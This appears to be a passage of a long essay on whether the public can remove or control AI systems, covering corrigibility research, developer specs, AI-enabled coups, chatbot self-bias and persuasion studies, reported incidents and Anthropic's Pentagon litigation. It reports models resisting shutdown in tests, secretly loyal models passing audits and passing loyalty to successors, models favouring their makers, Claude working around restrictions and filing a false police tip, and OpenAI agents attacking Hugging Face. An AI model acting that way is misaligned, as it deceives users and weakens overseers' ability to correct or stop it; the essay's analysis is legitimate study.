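An AI in the off-switch game that is 99% sure its action is right will ignore a human who errs one time in ten, but a corrigible AI will stop for that human even if it is certain the human is making a mistake. The removal view needs a corrigible AI, because a public that has to persuade a system before switching it off doesn't really have the power to remove it.

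Researchers have tried several ways to build a corrigible AI, meaning one that doesn't resist being corrected or switched off. Soares and his colleagues explored making an AI indifferent to whether anyone switches it off, but *The Veto Variable* describes stable indifference as an unsolved problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of built-in values can guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game. The values are strictly ranked, so no amount of success at a task can compensate for interfering with the switch, and the AI doesn't have to be uncertain about what people want. But the proof is about a mathematical model, and a developer would still have to train a real system to have those values.

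The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests building an AI that has no preference between running for a short time and a long time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid. Thorstad objects that such agents pass up benefits that people would want. In a game that lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button to extend it to five, an ordinary agent will press the button to collect more coins. Thornley's kind will press it only about half the time, however many coins are at stake. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax", and a developer in a competitive market has a reason to avoid it.

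Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is more hopeful about ordinary training. According to *The Veto Variable*, he thinks training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown may produce a corrigible AI that tends to stay corrigible.

### What developers ask of their models

The leading developers now write down how they want their models to respond to correction. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the constitution's principles in training to criticise and revise its answers. The constitution's top priority, above Claude's other ethical values, is for Claude to be "broadly safe", which means not undermining legitimate human oversight, including Anthropic's decisions to retrain Claude or shut it down. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that Anthropic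 also wants its core values to take precedence over its lesser policies and users' intentions.

Anthropic wants Claude to accept oversight because training is imperfect, so Claude could have bad values without knowing it. The off-switch game involves similar uncertainty, but Anthropic doesn't want Claude's acceptance to depend on agreeing with this argument. Claude may object openly and refuse work it finds abhorrent, but it must not lie, sabotage the work or copy itself elsewhere to escape correction.

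OpenAI revised its rulebook, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes a new section requiring models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report any sign that oversight has failed. A model should warn people who seem to be making a mistake, but should not replace their decision with its own. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the new rules.

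Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 is the bluntest, requiring that its models never resist correction or shutdown and that they count any breach of the code as a failure, as BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports. A model therefore couldn't justify bypassing a restriction on the grounds that it had completed its task. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, called the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "a warning shot". *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027.

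The main disagreement is over how far a model should have values of its own. OpenAI says its models should not autonomously pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity. Its models instead follow a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users. Some critics of Anthropic think this is safer, because an AI that cares about the long-term good might conclude that it has to escape human control to achieve it. An AI that only follows instructions has less reason to resist shutdown. It also has less reason to refuse a bad instruction, so preventing harm depends more on which kinds of request its developer has told it to refuse.

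In tests, leading models usually accept shutdown when people ask for it clearly, but some have resisted it in some situations.

Even perfect compliance by an AI would not give the public the power to remove it. OpenAI writes the highest-ranking rules in its models' chain of command, and Claude defers to Anthropic's official decision-making because current law and custom make Anthropic responsible for it. A developer can remove its own corrigible model, but whether anyone else can depends on what power they have over the developer.

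### How controllers could use AI to stay in power

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got inside to hold a vote, and they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag the lawmakers out but did not obey. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

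A ruler can't defy an election without soldiers and officials who obey, as Marcos found in 1986. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. A very small group could then seize or keep power, even in an established democracy. This would be deliberate, unlike gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence without anyone planning it.

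The simplest way to work against removal would be to do it openly. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey the head of government personally, and justify each replacement as a way to save money or keep up with a rival country.

The leaders of an AI company could instead secretly train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its customers. The model might pass every security test before an army installed it. Because AI increasingly helps to build new AI, the model could also build the same hidden loyalty into its successors.

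A few people inside a company or government might also get sole use of a model far better than any rival's at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy. They could use it to gather power for months before anyone outside knew it existed.

The first two dangers are worse when the AIs are copies of one model. Suppose a plan needs 900 of 1,000 soldiers to obey, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, about 800 will obey and the plan will almost certainly fail. If the soldiers are instead 1,000 copies of one AI model that has an 80% chance of obeying, either all of them obey or none do, so the plan has an 80% chance of succeeding. Real soldiers influence one another, so this example overstates the difference, but a ruler has to win over human soldiers unit by unit and would have to win over a model only once.

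Using the same model in many places can also help the public, because a model that reliably refuses to take part in a coup will refuse in every office and barracks that uses it.

### Safeguards and objections

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to adopt rules against helping anyone seize power and to build those rules into their models. They say developers should also let auditors search the models for secret loyalties, and should give several independent groups access to their most powerful systems so that no small group has sole use of them. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

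If three independent models each controlled an essential part of the army, and each had an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all three would obey would be about 51%. Splitting control this way would help less in practice, because models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes.

AI can do a great deal of office work in 2026, but armies and police forces still consist mostly of people, so one could object that an AI-enabled coup is a long way off. Governments do have time, but now is also the best time to agree on rules, because nobody yet knows whom a coup would favour. A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI. With few human helpers left to check on it, the dictator might hand power to a system that nobody controlled. That risk could deter a cautious person, but it makes an attempt by a reckless one more dangerous for everybody else.

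The safeguards have drawbacks. Sharing a model that can break into computer networks gives more people the chance to misuse it or let it leak. Auditors may miss a loyalty that appears only in circumstances they didn't think to test.

It is also hard to tell a model what counts as seizing power, because in a real crisis both sides usually claim that the law supports them, and the model may have only one side's account. If it wrongly believed that removing an official was illegal and refused to help, it could undo a lawful dismissal, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

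### Accepting shutdown without obeying every order

Suppose the city's voters recall the mayor, but the mayor refuses to leave. The mayor tells K to move the organisers of the recall to the bottom of the housing list, and tells the city's other AI systems to lock the new mayor's staff out of their accounts. Systems that obey every command from their controllers will do both. This obedience would let the mayor switch K off at any time, but it also helps the mayor avoid removal.

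A model can escape part of this problem if it accepts any order to stop but not every order to act. K could refuse to punish the organisers and still let the mayor switch it off. The mayor would then need clerks to change the list by hand, and clerks can refuse. (This works only while the city still has clerks who know how.)

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. But Claude must not resist shutdown or retraining, even if it has strong evidence that the people in charge of it are behaving very badly. In that case, Claude should stop helping them and do nothing more.

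Shutdown can do harm. If an AI system counted votes or monitored the police, a mayor could gain by switching it off at the right moment. Retraining is a bigger weakness, because the people who control the model can train it not to refuse an order and then repeat the order. Anthropic could address this by telling Claude to resist retraining by people it judges illegitimate. But a Claude that had bad values or had been deceived would then resist the people trying to correct it. Some critics think Anthropic has already gone too far, since a model that learns to refuse its developer in a few cases may become less willing to accept correction in general.

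Much therefore depends on how many people must agree before a model is retrained. If a chief executive can order retraining alone and in secret, the model's refusal offers little protection against that chief executive. If several people who answer to different bodies must agree, any of them can refuse, as the commanders in Seoul did.

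## Can the public judge AI when AI supplies the information?

South Koreans knew within minutes that President Yoon had declared martial law, because he announced it on television. People seldom get such clear notice of misconduct involving AI. If the company behind K, the city's housing system, sold applicants' files, it would try to keep the sale secret. Residents who wondered whether to trust K might ask an AI assistant, possibly one made by the same company.

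The threat of removal restrains the company only if residents can do four things:

- Learn that something went wrong. Somebody has to discover that the files are for sale.
- Attribute it to the right party. The files might have come from the company, a housing officer or a hacker.
- Compare the alternatives. Residents need to know whether the rival's system or the city's staff would keep the files safer.
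- Coordinate. A voter who knows all this can't remove K unless about 50 others vote the same way.

Poor information makes the deterrence condition harder to meet. In the earlier example, an official lost power with probability 0.7 after bad conduct and 0.4 after good conduct. Now suppose voters overlook misconduct with probability m, and wrongly believe an honest official has misbehaved with probability f. The chance of removal becomes 0.7 − 0.3m after bad conduct and 0.4 + 0.3f after good conduct, so the gap is

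p_bad − p_good = 0.3 × (1 − m − f)

If keeping power is worth 10 to a company and the misconduct is worth 2, the gap has to exceed 0.2 to deter it, so m and f must add up to less than a third. If both are 0.2, the gap is 0.18, and the company gains more from the misconduct than it expects to lose. False accusations therefore weaken deterrence as much as missed offences do, because a company that expects blame whatever it does has less reason to behave.

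### Do voters blame the right people?

In retrospective voting, people judge officials by past results. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), doubt that voters do this well. In their best-known example, sharks killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916 and scared off summer tourists. President Woodrow Wilson could not have done anything about the sharks, yet Achen and Bartels estimate that the attacks cost him about three percentage points in the state's beach counties that November. They also estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

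Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall replied in 2018 with data on every fatal shark attack in American history and on presidential elections since 1872. They found little evidence that attacks hurt the president's party, and the New Jersey result weakened when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways. Achen and Bartels stood by their result. Most other attacks killed one swimmer, which may not ruin a tourist season as New Jersey's four deaths in twelve days did.

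Shark attacks matter less for deterrence than they seem to. An attack presumably costs honest and dishonest presidents about the same number of votes, so it raises p_good and p_bad together and hardly changes the gap between them. Deterrence would suffer more if voters couldn't tell an honest president from a dishonest one, and we can't tell from Fowler and Hall's shark data whether they can.

Voters also have trouble rewarding prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that Americans rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage. AI companies may face the same problem, because the public can't see the accidents a careful company prevents.

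Information from a reliable source can help. In 2003 Brazil's government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with those whose audits came out afterwards. Publication before the elections hurt corrupt mayors' chances of re-election, especially in towns with a local radio station. But in 2019 Thad Dunning and colleagues reported on randomised trials of voter information campaigns that they had coordinated in several countries, and found that the campaigns had no overall effect on how people voted. Coordination among voters might explain some of the difference. People who hear about a corrupt mayor on the radio know that their neighbours have probably heard it too, while someone who gets a leaflet can't be sure that anyone else has read it.

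### How reliable are AI answers about the news?

In a Reuters Institute survey of nine countries, 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, 2026). A smaller share, 10%, use chatbots for news (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). People click on fewer links when a search produces an AI summary (Brookings, *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*), so they are less likely to notice when the summary is wrong.

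The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published their latest audit of AI news answers in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, according to the German broadcaster DW. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

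Developers have since replaced the models behind these assistants, and the broadcasters who ran the audit compete with AI companies for an audience. The 45% figure also doesn't show whether people would be better informed without AI, which depends on what they would have read instead.

Newer tests still find many errors. In May 2026 the company Forum AI published the results of putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the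 most sensitive topics. But some gave outdated information as current, or described the rules in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A mistake like that could cause a family to miss an appeal deadline.

Researchers at the University of Copenhagen tested popular chatbots with a questionnaire from Denmark's 2022 election and found that all of them tended to favour certain parties (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

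Thousands of the city's residents may make the same mistake about K if they all ask the same model. If each resident got a different wrong answer instead, many of the errors would cancel out in a vote.

### Do chatbots favour their own makers?

Some do, though the effect is usually small. For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 damaging news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 kinds of prompt. Other models graded how favourable each answer was. Some models are kind to everyone, and some stories look bad whoever tells them, so Finke and Casper allowed for both. They then calculated how much more favourable each company's models were to that company. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models gave it only favourable answers and gave its rivals only unfavourable ones, and 0 would mean no bias:

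| Company | Bias towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The scores for Alibaba, Meta and Google are too close to zero to count as evidence of bias. In one of the more extreme answers, xAI's Grok 4.3 discussed a report that Grok had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. It told the user they did not need to change their dealings with xAI, and praised the company's openness.

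A user couldn't detect most of this bias from a few conversations, because it appears only when researchers compare thousands of answers. At all four companies whose models had a measurable bias, the newest model had the least. Developers may be reducing the bias, or newer models may show less of it because they are better at recognising tests.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to those people might really ask. In one, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the user mentioned Anthropic than when they mentioned a rival. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Gemini was slightly less favourable when the company was Google. In another question, a user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid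 one. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting, compared with only 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic.

Claude's answers sometimes mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged bias. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results may make it look worse than its rivals. Still, both studies found that Claude favours Anthropic and that Google's models don't favour Google. Their findings on OpenAI differ, perhaps because their questions covered different things.

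Nobody has established why the bias exists. A company might train it into its models to protect its reputation, or by accident if the training data includes a lot of praise from its own staff. Telling a model who made it may also have an effect. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers gave models a different identity, the models came to favor the company associated with that identity, even when both the identity and the company were fictitious.

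The bias can affect what a model does as well as what it writes. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which AI agents wrote software that needed to call an AI model. Claude chose Anthropic's tools more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When the researchers said the other company's tools were better, Codex usually switched, but Claude didn't. Agents designing a system to evaluate AI also tended to choose their own model as the judge. A city that let its AI supplier's model choose an evaluator for K could easily end up with a favourable judge.

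There seems to be no good test of whether chatbots favour AI companies as a group, or AI over human staff. Finke and Casper compared how models treat their own makers with how they treat other AI companies, so their method couldn't detect a bias towards the whole industry. Researchers could test for that bias with pairs of stories that are identical except that the wrongdoer makes AI in one and medicines in the other. The answer would matter to the city's S-first voters, who want staff to handle housing applications. If all chatbots were biased towards AI, voters who asked several for a second opinion would get the same bias each time.

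### How far can AI change people's minds?

AI is already better than skilled people at persuading strangers by text. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United Kingdom how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had them chat with a human or an AI, and asked again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

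Forcing the AI to write short messages at human speed closed the gap in persuasiveness between it and the debaters it had beaten, while coaching the debaters against it did not. The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. AI seems to persuade largely by supplying more information than a person can. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were almost no more likely to suspect dishonesty when more of the claims were false.

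Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a chat about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report two experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

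Most of AI's effect on opinions fades, however. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People in these experiments had also agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot, for a median of 14 minutes, which few people do in ordinary life.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For some users, the chatbot secretly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Over eight weeks, this moved support by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect. Other users used an ordinary chatbot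 for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

The secret campaign had few chances to raise basic income, and its arguments had little effect even when users saw them. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. Among users who saw the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, and those whose conversations offered more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded. A passing mention of basic income may be much weaker than a whole conversation about it. Users in the secret campaign were also slightly more likely than others to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it or to recommend it.

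A determined company could do more than the researchers, who changed only the chatbot's instructions. It could train a model to be more persuasive or slant its answers on many subjects at once. Even a shift of one point could matter in a close vote. If the city were about to remove K by 51 votes to 49, one voter changing sides would produce a tie.

A vote on AI also gives the company opportunities for persuasion that the experiment lacked. A resident who asks an assistant whether the city should keep K has already raised the subject, so the assistant can argue at length without seeming to intrude. Such questions are still rare, though that may change as people rely more on assistants. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

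A company could also influence a vote by choosing which side its AI will help. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply the most persuasive models can decide which positions those models will argue for. If K's company also made the best campaign assistant, it could let residents who wanted to keep K use the assistant to write leaflets and deny it to the others.

### Incidents that only the developer can see

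Even a perfectly fair chatbot can't tell people about an incident that nobody has disclosed. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

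Anthropic published a wider account on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

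The false tip did little harm, but it shows how dependent the public can be on a developer to disclose that something went wrong. To the police, it presumably looked like any other bad tip. Anthropic had the records that could connect the tip to Claude, and took two months to make the connection and report it. A council that had voted in August on whether to use Claude would not have known about it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month, Hugging Face noticed first and told OpenAI, but a victim can do that only if it knows it was attacked and by whom.

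Detection may become harder for developers too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning.

Companies also have a reason not to disclose incidents. Suppose two developers have the same number of incidents, but one publishes all of them and the other publishes none. Voters and customers who judge by what they have heard will punish the more honest company. In the formula, this raises f for companies that report and keeps m high for those that don't.

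### How AI can help people check AI and officials

People can also use AI themselves to contest decisions. If the city refused a family housing, the family could use its right to an explanation and then ask an assistant what the explanation meant. The assistant could compare the recorded income with the family's payslips, find the deadline and draft an appeal. In Medicare Advantage, only about one in nine refusals leads to an appeal, although most appeals succeed at least partly, so cheap help could correct many mistakes.

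Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin studied more than a million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and found that people whose complaints showed signs of AI writing were more likely to get relief from the company. These people may have had stronger cases or more experience of complaining. But when the researchers had participants judge complaints with and without ChatGPT's edits in experiments, the edited complaints also did better.

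AI can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a large effect for one conversation. The same ability to supply many relevant claims quickly can mislead or inform people, depending on whether the claims are true.

Citizens can also use AI to check officials. In 2016 a group of Brazilian volunteers began Operação Serenata de Amor, which searches the expense claims of members of Congress for suspicious payments. Few people would have the patience to read thousands of restaurant receipts by hand, so a program called Rosie flags unusual claims and volunteers then examine them. By early 2017 the volunteers had reported hundreds of claims to the lower house. Rosie later posted its findings on Twitter, where voters could see them without waiting for Congress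 to act.

One objection is that everyone can use the same tools. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn that agencies may receive more AI-written submissions than they can read. Officials have often treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares about an issue, but AI lets anyone produce one in seconds. If the housing tribunal received ten times as many appeals with the same staff, families with strong cases might wait longer. The tribunal could use AI to sort the appeals, but a family challenging one AI system would then depend on another to get a hearing.

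AI probably helps most with claims that people can check against a document, such as whether an income figure is wrong or an expense claim is improper. It helps less with questions such as whether K is good for the city, because the user has no such document to check the answer against. AI's help is also more trustworthy when the assistant comes from someone other than the company or agency it is checking.

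### Independent sources, access and incident reports

People who want to judge an AI company need at least one good source of information that the company doesn't control. Asking a rival's chatbot is an easy first step, and Finke and Casper suggest that journalists use models from more than one company, or no models at all, for politically sensitive work. But different models often make the same mistakes, so people also need reporters and auditors who can check the facts without AI. Full Fact argues that auditors must not be embedded in the companies they assess. Outside auditors can have interests too, as the EBU's broadcasters do, which is a reason to have several with different interests. It also helps if those being audited can't choose whether or when it happens, as mayors couldn't under Brazil's audit lottery.

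Outside researchers also need access to the systems people actually use. Finke and Casper used an interface for software developers, and they acknowledge that models might behave differently there than in a normal chat. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot, which let them control its instructions. They are optimistic that independent audits could catch covert persuasion, since it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. This holds for a chatbot that gives everyone the same slant, but one that adapted its arguments to what it remembered about each user might show no slant to an auditor with a new account. To catch it, researchers would need real conversations, with the users' consent and protection for their privacy, and a record of when the company changed the model or its instructions.

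Incident reports cover what neither reporters nor auditors can find, because only the developer has the records. The reports need to reach someone outside the company quickly and identify the model involved, so that people blame the right one. Companies will be more willing to report accidents if hiding them hurts the company more than admitting them. American aviation has applied this idea since 1976. A pilot who makes an unintentional mistake and promptly reports it to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but crimes and deliberate violations don't qualify. A similar system for AI would have to accept minor cases such as the Philadelphia tip, because a model that misleads the police in July without harming anyone might do it again with a tip that names a real person.

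## Should a public override reach AI safety limits and refusals?

Suppose the city's residents learn exactly how K works and want to change what it does. K has safety limits, which are restrictions its developer sets in training, in software or by contract. Some residents think there are too few limits and others think there are too many. The power to dismiss K's company helps the first group much more than the second.

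### Four demands

The residents could make four kinds of demand. The last column shows what they get if the company refuses and the city removes K:

| Demand | Example | Result of removing K |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Switch K off | K is off |
| Forbid a use | Don't use K to pick tenants for eviction | K no longer picks tenants |
| Tighten a limit | Make K ignore applicants' postcodes | K no longer uses postcodes |
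| Lift a limit | Make K predict who will fall behind on the rent, which it now refuses to do | The city still has no predictions from K |

Removal satisfies the first three demands by itself because it stops whatever the residents objected to, though they may miss K's other work. It can't satisfy the fourth, because the residents want something from K that they can't get once they have switched it off. The threat of removal may still persuade the company to lift the limit, just as a mayor may build a bridge to stay popular. But if the mayor refuses, Riker's voters can only elect someone else. They can't force the mayor to build it.

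The removal view supports a public power to stop an AI system, forbid a use or tighten a limit. It also lets the public look for a supplier with fewer limits. But it does not by itself justify forcing an unwilling supplier to lift its limits, which needs a further argument.

Forcing an AI company to lift a safety limit would have some precedent. American law has long required railways and electricity companies to serve all comers, because their customers often had nowhere else to go, and governments have ordered factories to produce weapons in wartime. But an electricity company has to deliver only what it already sells, while lifting a safety limit can mean making a company's staff build something they think is dangerous. The case for compelling them is weak when another company will do the work willingly. A city that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need to compel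 anybody, since it can retrain the model itself.

### Anthropic's two bans

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic lift a limit on the military's use of Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify and attack a target without a human decision. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to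 do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

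Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on 24 February 2026. He called their concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut out suppliers whose products might endanger national security. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defence orders first.

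The two threats are hard to reconcile, as Lin later remarked, because the designation treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the Defense Production Act treats it as essential. They also belong to different rows of the table, since the designation would remove a supplier, while the Act would compel that supplier to lift a limit. The government never used the Act, and it is unclear whether the Act could make a company change a product as well as deliver it.

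Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which he accused of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On 3 March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

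### How the courts ruled

Each designation led to its own lawsuit. Lin heard the challenge to the designation made under a defence procurement law that originated in 2010. On 27 August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

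Much of her reasoning rests on the government's own documents. Michael wrote in his four-page memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By the summer the government had largely backed away from the memo's other main claim, that Anthropic could access models the military was already using. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. In Lin's August order, the remaining complaint was about trust, and it rested mostly on Anthropic's criticism of the government.

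A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law speaks of a risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so part of the disagreement between the courts comes from the statutes. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can pose such a risk without meaning any harm. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he read "manipulate" as meaning simply to arrange or control skilfully, so that the question was what Anthropic does and not why. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

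Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the same law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce contract terms the Pentagon finds too restrictive. Whitford (2026) reported that at the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach".

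The courts also disagreed about motive, which matters under either law. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Lin thought Anthropic would not have faced such penalties if it had refused in private. The timing doesn't settle this, because Anthropic's public refusal and the Pentagon's deadline were a day apart. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement, which supports the majority's view, though newspapers had covered the dispute since January. The memo's complaints about the press support Lin's view, as do the two years in which the Pentagon worked under the same restrictions, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and raised no security concern.

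For now both rulings stand. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic is excluded from Pentagon contracts but can work with other agencies, and that military contractors can use Claude outside their Pentagon work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

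### Declining a supplier and punishing it

When Lin first blocked the measures in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Neither court doubted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and on the removal view it doesn't need a good reason to do so.

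It is harder to tell which of the government's measures went beyond that. One test is whether a measure would make sense if the Pentagon's only aim were to avoid depending on Claude. A ban on Claude inside targeting software passes, even if a contractor wrote the software, but a rule that stops a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts does not.

| Measure | Declining or punishing? | Result in court |
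|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops using Claude | Declining | Both courts allowed it |
| Contractors can't use Claude in Pentagon work | Mostly declining | The D.C. Circuit upheld it under the 2018 law, though Lin struck down the designation under the older one |
| All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Some of each | Lin blocked it |
| Military contractors can't do any business with Anthropic | Punishing | Lin blocked it |

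The all-agency ban is the least clear case. A president runs the executive branch and can presumably have views about what it buys. But a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't affect a housing agency that uses Claude to summarise letters, and Trump gave Anthropic's politics as a reason in his order, calling it a "woke company".

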